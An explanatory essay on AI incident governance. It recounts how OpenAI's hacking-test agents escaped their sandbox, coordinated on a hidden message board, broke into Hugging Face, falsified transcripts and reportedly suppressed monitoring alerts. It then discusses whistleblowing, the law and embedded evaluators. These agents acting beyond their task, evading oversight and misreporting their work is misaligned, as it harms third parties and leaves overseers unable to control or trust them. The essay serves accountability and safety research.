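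A rule against all blame would go too far, since it would protect an employee who deliberately evades a review, as someone at xAI seems to have done. The psychologist James Reason discusses a useful test in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), which is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing the employee will not prevent someone else from repeating it. Keeping the investigation separate from any disciplinary process also helps, because an engineer can then explain what she did to people who do not decide whether she keeps her job.

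Like its staff, the company takes a risk when it reports its own failures frankly, because the report helps anyone who wants to sue it. The same report also helps others avoid those failures.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The main one was a research model that the company never intended to release. To measure the models' full ability, staff ran them with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledges that it should never have happened.

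The agents were looking for ways to pass their test. They were supposed to work separately, but they were using a shared internal service as a message board. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what the staff had seen.

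| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the internal service | They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and removed the agents' access |
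| 7 July | The service was running again with new restrictions | They resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in by itself, and that OpenAI realised only days later that its tests were the source.

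### Which safeguards failed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the technical barriers failed. Its staff noticed the message board twice before the attack, in late May and on 27 June, but the company had no reliable way of informing the leaders responsible for detection and response. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to those leaders on 5 July.

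The decision on 27 June to let the test continue seems to have been the most harmful one. Responders knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended and using the internal service to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff still advised against stopping the test. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. The staff may have thought odd behaviour was normal for a hacking test, which would be an understandable mistake. If the rule had been to pause the run after any unauthorised communication between agents, they would not have had to make that judgement.

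OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July after fixing the known weaknesses in the service. Engineers had treated the event as a software security fault. Nobody in charge had asked why the agents were attacking the service, and the same kind of agents went back to the same kind of impossible tasks. If the restart had required a fresh review, reviewers might have asked that question.

OpenAI had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after the incident. Even so, leaving these tests out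 is hard to defend, because they combined a strong model, reduced safeguards and instructions to hack.

### How OpenAI responded

Containment was slow at first. The alert came just after noon, Universal Time, on 19 July. Within three hours the agents had read hundreds of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys, and by late afternoon they had administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it found another version still running. A company needs an accurate inventory of its models to know when it has switched them all off.

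OpenAI did better at preserving records. On 5 July it saved the storage of the compromised service. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account the agents used. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, which let the companies connect the two investigations. In early August, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion.

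OpenAI's corrections address most of the failures it identified. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model involved, uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning, OpenAI now requires its reasoning to be monitored. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, OpenAI might have paused the tests two hours before the agents read its passwords and keys.

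OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

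It is less clear who has checked that the corrections work. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee oversaw the corrections through their usual procedures, but it has not published what either found. A check is necessary because the 30-minute rule works only if alerts arrive. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI later reported, in early October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

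### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer their questions and supply more data. They spoke to nine researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

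METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal its answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which investigators would normally treat as a reliable record. The falsifications that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

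METR relied heavily on AI for its analysis because there was so much material. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, although the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. The analysis contained errors that METR did not notice for some time, and GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

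OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR was not to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned corrections. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of METR's terms, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its choices in drafting and editing.

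A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blames OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States, and to be free to publish without the company's approval. The comparison is fair, because air crash investigators examine the airline's management as well as the aircraft, whereas METR examined only the agents. METR's report therefore does not explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, and neither does OpenAI's own report.

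METR's work still has value despite these limits. The raw transcripts gave it strong evidence about the agents, and OpenAI brought it in while the company's own investigation was still under way. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. An assessor already embedded in the company could begin sooner and would know whom to ask.

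### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs, broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

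California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law. For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order could matter far more than the fines.

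OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to its technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework, and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. METR has documented similar behaviour by other companies' agents, which gives his first point some support. But if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it, so his defence partly supports the state's case. The suit also concerns decisions that OpenAI alone made, such as running these tests without its own monitors.

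The state and OpenAI differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came first, and a call to Hugging Face then revealed the connection. The difference matters because it determines whether OpenAI's monitoring worked late or did not work at all.

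The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap is concerning, but it doesn't by itself prove concealment, because some incidents may have been minor and the two counts may use different definitions. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing a short entry for every incident, including those it considers trivial.

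The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, the risk of a lawsuit may be the reason, since it gives the company's lawyers an incentive to release as little as possible. Legislators could reduce that incentive with something like the aviation scheme, which protects against penalties for minor incidents that are reported promptly. It would not cover serious incidents, such as an attack on another company. The lawsuit could establish what METR had no mandate to examine, because a court can order OpenAI to produce its internal messages from 27 June and have the people who wrote them testify.

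## Protecting staff who raise concerns

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter dated 29 October in which twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives repeated this account to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the account is right, a correct warning reached people who could act on it, but no procedure required them to investigate.

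### What reviewers cannot find for themselves

Reviewers mostly see the tests that builders ran and the records they kept. Unless someone on the team tells them, reviewers will not learn that the team ran a test five times and submitted only the best result, or that a manager told an engineer to leave a warning out of a report. The person who speaks up risks their bonus, their next project and perhaps their job, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

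Fear of punishment reduces the chance that someone reports a problem by a larger proportion when fewer people know about it. Suppose three engineers know that their team skipped a test, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If they then see the company punish a colleague for speaking up, and each engineer's chance of reporting falls to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 27%. If twenty people knew, the same change would lower it only from 99% to 88%.

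### A procedure that staff can use

The engineer's manager is the quickest person to tell, but he may be the one who skipped the test. She also needs to be able to report to the risk officer, through an anonymous channel, or to a director on the board's safety committee. Reports to the director should not pass through the chief executive's office first. Anonymous channels work best if investigators can send questions back through them. In a team of four, the details of a report may still identify her, so she needs protection even if she reports anonymously.

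The company might acknowledge each report within two working days and decide within ten whether to investigate. A report about a system that could be doing harm now should go the same day to someone who can pause that system. If a deadline passes without an answer, the report should go automatically to the board committee, so that managers cannot block it by doing nothing.

The investigator should not report to anyone the complaint is about. An internal auditor may be suitable, or an outside lawyer if the board committee hires her and receives her findings. The investigator should tell the engineer what she found and what the company did about it, even if the answer is nothing. An employee who hears nothing for three months will reasonably assume that nobody investigated, and may call a journalist.

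Retaliation can be as mild as a poor appraisal, a dull project or the loss of access to a model. For a year after an employee files a report, the company could require the committee's approval before anyone dismisses or transfers that employee or cuts their pay. The committee would check how the company had treated other employees for the same conduct. This comparison would also help the company, because an employee who expects to be fired for good reason might file a report to avoid dismissal.

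### The 2024 dispute over silence

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises.

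The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up such agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

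In August 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI to show that it was not silencing staff. His letter also cited employees' concerns that testing of GPT-4o had been rushed, according to the Press Herald (2024). OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

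The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three and that its stated reason was how they had handled information rather than the quality of their work, but they disagree on most other points.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Were the rules clear? | Yes, and an investigation found that all three broke them | OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation |
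| Did they mishandle information? | Yes, outside established procedures | They acted within their jobs and gave no confidential information to outsiders |
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | For a breach of trust, not for raising safety concerns or speaking out | Balesni believes it was for putting safety above the company's near-term interests |

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports OpenAI's first account, which was that the three had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company repeated the charge after the letter appeared. But ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific about what they had done.

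Korbak says he was METR's technical contact during its Hugging Face investigation, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and coordinated with directors and senior executives.

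Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but they did not. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If that was why OpenAI dismissed her, it punished her for the kind of candour an organisation needs when something goes wrong. OpenAI may have had other grounds, but it has not named any publicly.

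All three deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals. They mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

According to press reports cited in the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI also checked the researchers' personal phones. It reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. People use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as for concealment. Here it mainly removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI's charge.

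The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. That fits retaliation, but it also fits OpenAI's account, since people who discuss safety publicly tend to have many outside contacts. The public evidence does not settle the motive. An investigator with access to the emails could quickly check whether Balesni's managers knew what he was sharing and whether Wang had asked to lose her access. The Safety and Security Committee could appoint an investigator from outside the company and publish a summary of the findings.

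The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. In their letter, they called the three "apparent whistleblowers", although the researchers say they were doing their assigned work.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees after they worked with outsiders can frighten other staff, even if OpenAI was right. Staff who know only that much cannot tell which conversations broke a rule, so the safe response is to talk to outsiders less. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by explaining which rule each person broke and when the rule came into force.

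### Confidentiality and outside investigators

A company that invites outside investigators has to tell them things it would not tell the public. It also has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as unfixed security holes, customers' data and the design of future models. If employees need approval for every answer, managers decide what the investigators learn, but if employees can say anything, one careless message may expose a secret unrelated to the investigation.

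OpenAI's terms already let it remove most non-public information from METR's report before publication. If the investigators have signed confidentiality agreements, it is better to control the published report than the conversation itself. The investigators can then follow up a surprising answer immediately, and the company can still keep a security hole out of the report.

Before an investigation starts, a company should write down what its staff can discuss freely, what needs approval and what is off limits. In an investigation like METR's, staff might be free to discuss the agents' transcripts but need approval to discuss an unreleased model's architecture. Staff also need a named person who answers questions about unclear cases within a day, and a messaging channel that keeps records. The company should not discipline anyone for following the advice they receive, even if it later changes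 the rule. Investigators should still be able to interview staff without their managers present.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, compares the dismissals with OpenAI's promises. On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea, and on 29 September OpenAI signed the White House accord on outside auditors. The dismissals became public two days later. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

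Koch and his co-writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but they have identified a real conflict. Evaluators with an employee's access would routinely hear things that OpenAI treats as confidential. A promise of access still does not entitle employees to share whatever they like. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to set out how staff may work with them.

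### Resigning instead

Some employees leave rather than report. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, speaking for himself, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. His public statement is modest evidence that Anthropic tolerates alarming opinions, but it does not answer Coxon's charge about the company's conduct.

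By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Resigning means giving up a job, which makes the person's concern more credible but doesn't show that she is right. The organisation also loses someone who could have noticed the next problem. A director should interview departing safety staff without managers present and keep a record of what they say. Robinson would be especially useful to interview, since whoever compiles a company's safety reports is likely to know what the reports left out.

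### Whom the law protects

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most powerful models. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers of all kinds, including contractors, job applicants and people who have left |
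| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| Internal channel | Anonymous, with monthly updates, at large developers | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months, at employers with 50 or more workers |
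| Remedies | Court orders while the case continues, legal fees, and remedies under other laws | Interim relief and full compensation, under national law |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in June 2026 might have struggled to show reasonable cause to fear harm on that scale. She would have had an easier case if the company was also breaking its own published safety framework, because SB 53 makes that a violation too.

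The law helps a dismissed employee most through its rules on proof. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court deciding whether to issue an early order must also consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from raising concerns. Early orders matter because cases can last for years. In 2017 the US workplace regulator OSHA ordered the bank Wells Fargo to rehire a manager it had dismissed in 2010, after he reported suspected fraud.

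SB 53 also requires a large developer to share anonymous reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report. That gives the board a source of information the chief executive does not control. From January 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised summary of the reports the state receives.

Luskin (2025) credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to tell staff their rights, but thinks it falls short. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The changes included removing contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on a product may not qualify either, because managing safety risks is not her job. She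 can still use California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, but it covers suspected violations of law, and a dangerous decision may be legal.

Neither METR nor Redwood Research is on SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures, so Korbak and Balesni could not rely on the law merely because they had spoken to outside safety experts. They would have a stronger claim if they had also warned a manager about a specific danger and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal.

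The EU directive protects staff who go public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. It also bars employers from using confidentiality agreements to take these rights away. An engineer in San Francisco probably could not use the directive against her American employer, but she could send information to the EU's AI Office, which opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so a European loan officer cannot yet report her bank for breaking them.

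### What the companies promise

OpenAI publishes a Raising Concerns Policy, which offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and preserves their right to go to the authorities. Under its Preparedness Framework, any employee can use that policy to report a breach of the framework. This covers more staff than SB 53, which protects only those with safety duties.

The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and required a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise meets one demand of the 2024 open letter and goes further than SB 53, which does not include the press or the public among the recipients of protected disclosures.

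A company's promise is easier to change than a statute, and an employee may find it harder to enforce in court. The OpenAI dismissals also show a gap in bans on retaliation. A company with such a ban can still dismiss someone for mishandling information, and if its information rules are vague, neither that person nor their colleagues can tell whether the dismissal was retaliation.

### Whether many reports are a bad sign

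Research in other industries gives executives little reason to worry that a busy reporting channel makes their company look dangerous. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reports at roughly a thousand US public companies. Companies whose staff reported more later faced fewer material lawsuits and lower government fines. The study cannot prove that reporting was the cause, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits.

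In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had higher rates of detected errors. She thought this was because nurses in those teams felt able to admit mistakes. She studied only eight units, and a larger comparison of English hospitals by Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues (2015) found no link between reporting rates and deaths, so a high number of reports doesn't prove that a hospital is safe.

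The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. A company can separate the two by having auditors look for problems before they see the reports.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports in the year, each about a different problem | 60 | 15 |
| Auditors' 20 problems that staff had already reported | 12 | 2 |
| Estimated share of problems that staff report | 60% | 10% |
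| Estimated number of problems | 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 | 15 ÷ 0.1 = 150 |

Company B has a quarter as many reports but probably more problems, and its managers know about far fewer of them. The estimate for B is rough because it depends on only two matches. Both estimates will also be too low if auditors and staff tend to notice the same obvious faults, since the problems that staff are afraid to report may also be the hardest for auditors to find.

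## Letting outsiders check the internal process

An internal auditor who finds that staff report only a tenth of a company's problems will tell the board, but customers and legislators will probably never hear about it. To find out whether a company's checks work, they have to rely on someone with inside access, and how freely that person can investigate and speak varies a great deal.

| | Internal auditor | Contracted assessor | Certification body | Regulator |
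|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The company, or the assessor's donors | The company | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry |
| Who sets the scope | The board's audit committee | The company and the assessor, by agreement | A published standard, for the part of the business the company puts forward | The law |
| What they see | In principle, everything | What the agreement allows | Documents, interviews and sampled records | What they can legally demand |
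| Who may publish | The company | The assessor, usually after the company's redactions | The company, which displays the certificate and usually keeps the report | The regulator, within confidentiality rules |

The scope of an outside assessment can matter more than the fee, which people tend to ask about. A bank could pay an excellent assessor to examine only the documentation of its loan model, then truthfully announce that the assessor found nothing wrong, even if the model was refusing half the reliable borrowers in one town.

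### What internal auditors add

Schuett, who adapted the three lines model to AI companies, argued in a separate paper that developers of advanced AI need an internal audit function. Auditors could find risk management practices that don't work and give the board more accurate information about risk. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledged that audits slow a company down and that senior managers can compromise the auditors' independence.

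An internal auditor has more time than a visiting reviewer and can return without negotiating access. In June 2026, an auditor at OpenAI could have listed every place where the company ran its models and marked which ones its misalignment monitors covered. The list would have shown that the monitors did not cover the hacking tests, weeks before the agents in those tests attacked Hugging Face.

Even very good internal auditors cannot satisfy outsiders by themselves, because the company decides who reads their reports. Suppose they examine ten safeguards and find serious faults in four. If the company publishes only the six favourable reports, it misleads outsiders even though every report is true. The company could make such omissions easier to notice by publishing the year's audit plan in January. But outsiders would still have only the company's word that the auditors were free to look where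 they wanted.

### Why assessors want to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the public gets it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and a model may recognise when it is being tested. Apollo points out that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

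METR tried an intermediate approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and planned to repeat the exercise periodically.

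An embedded assessor goes further and works within the company, with access to some of its records, systems and staff.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose work focuses on models during training and internal use.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring systems, some researchers | Six people for four months |
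| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about its training? | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | A continuing collaboration |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did OpenAI's tests miss? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run at first, with a separate assessment of monitoring planned |
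| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, some internal tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December |

Unlike the others' findings, Goodfire's are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less assurance than an independent assessment, because someone who helps to repair a training run is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

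Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out many of the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

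OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay OpenAI's releases.

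If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the disagreement with its contact at OpenAI and can then take it to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee is a better judge than the executives whose work Transluce is assessing, but its members are OpenAI's directors, and no outsider settles the dispute.

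Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the parties call attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI also pre-approves the employees who may talk to Apollo. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't pre-approved and wants to tell Apollo that her manager ignored an alarm would therefore have to do it with OpenAI's knowledge. This rule is most likely to deter employees like her, whom Apollo most needs to hear from.

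### What Apollo could conclude

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its subject as subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
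- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims. The findings below are invented to show how the terms would apply.

| Finding | May Apollo publish it? | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A model earned more reward in training when it hid a failed test | Yes, but OpenAI could have the supporting transcripts removed as confidential | Training rewarded this kind of deception at least once |
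| Two weeks of attempts failed to make a model tamper with its monitor | Yes | These testers failed, though the model may have recognised the test |
| An engineer says her team ignored an alarm in August | Only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence | If OpenAI declines, that Apollo could not use something it had heard |
| None of 10,000 transcripts from internal use contains attempted subversion | Yes | Such attempts were rare in the material Apollo saw |

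OpenAI is not allowed to demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence behind the finding. A reader might therefore learn that training rewarded deception but be unable to judge how serious the example was.

A favourable result would not rule out a large number of undetected attempts. If Apollo drew its 10,000 transcripts at random and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at a 95% confidence level. If OpenAI's staff and systems had produced 10 million transcripts in that period, those could include as many as 3,000 attempts. If Apollo recognised only half of the attempts it read, the limit would double to 6,000. If OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, the calculation would not apply, because nobody could say how the chosen ones differed from the rest.

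A single transcript can prove that a model attempted subversion, but ruling out such attempts requires wide access. The restrictions on access would therefore matter most if Apollo found nothing. Clean results from one model, however many, would not support the claim that OpenAI's models do not attempt subversion inside the company.

Apollo has already complained about the pilot's scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that scope stands, Apollo could say something about the incentives in that part of training but very little about internal use. Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. It went ahead partly because OpenAI agreed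 to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has now used that right, though it has not yet published any results.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

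Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help assessors find their own blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

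OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not pre-approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

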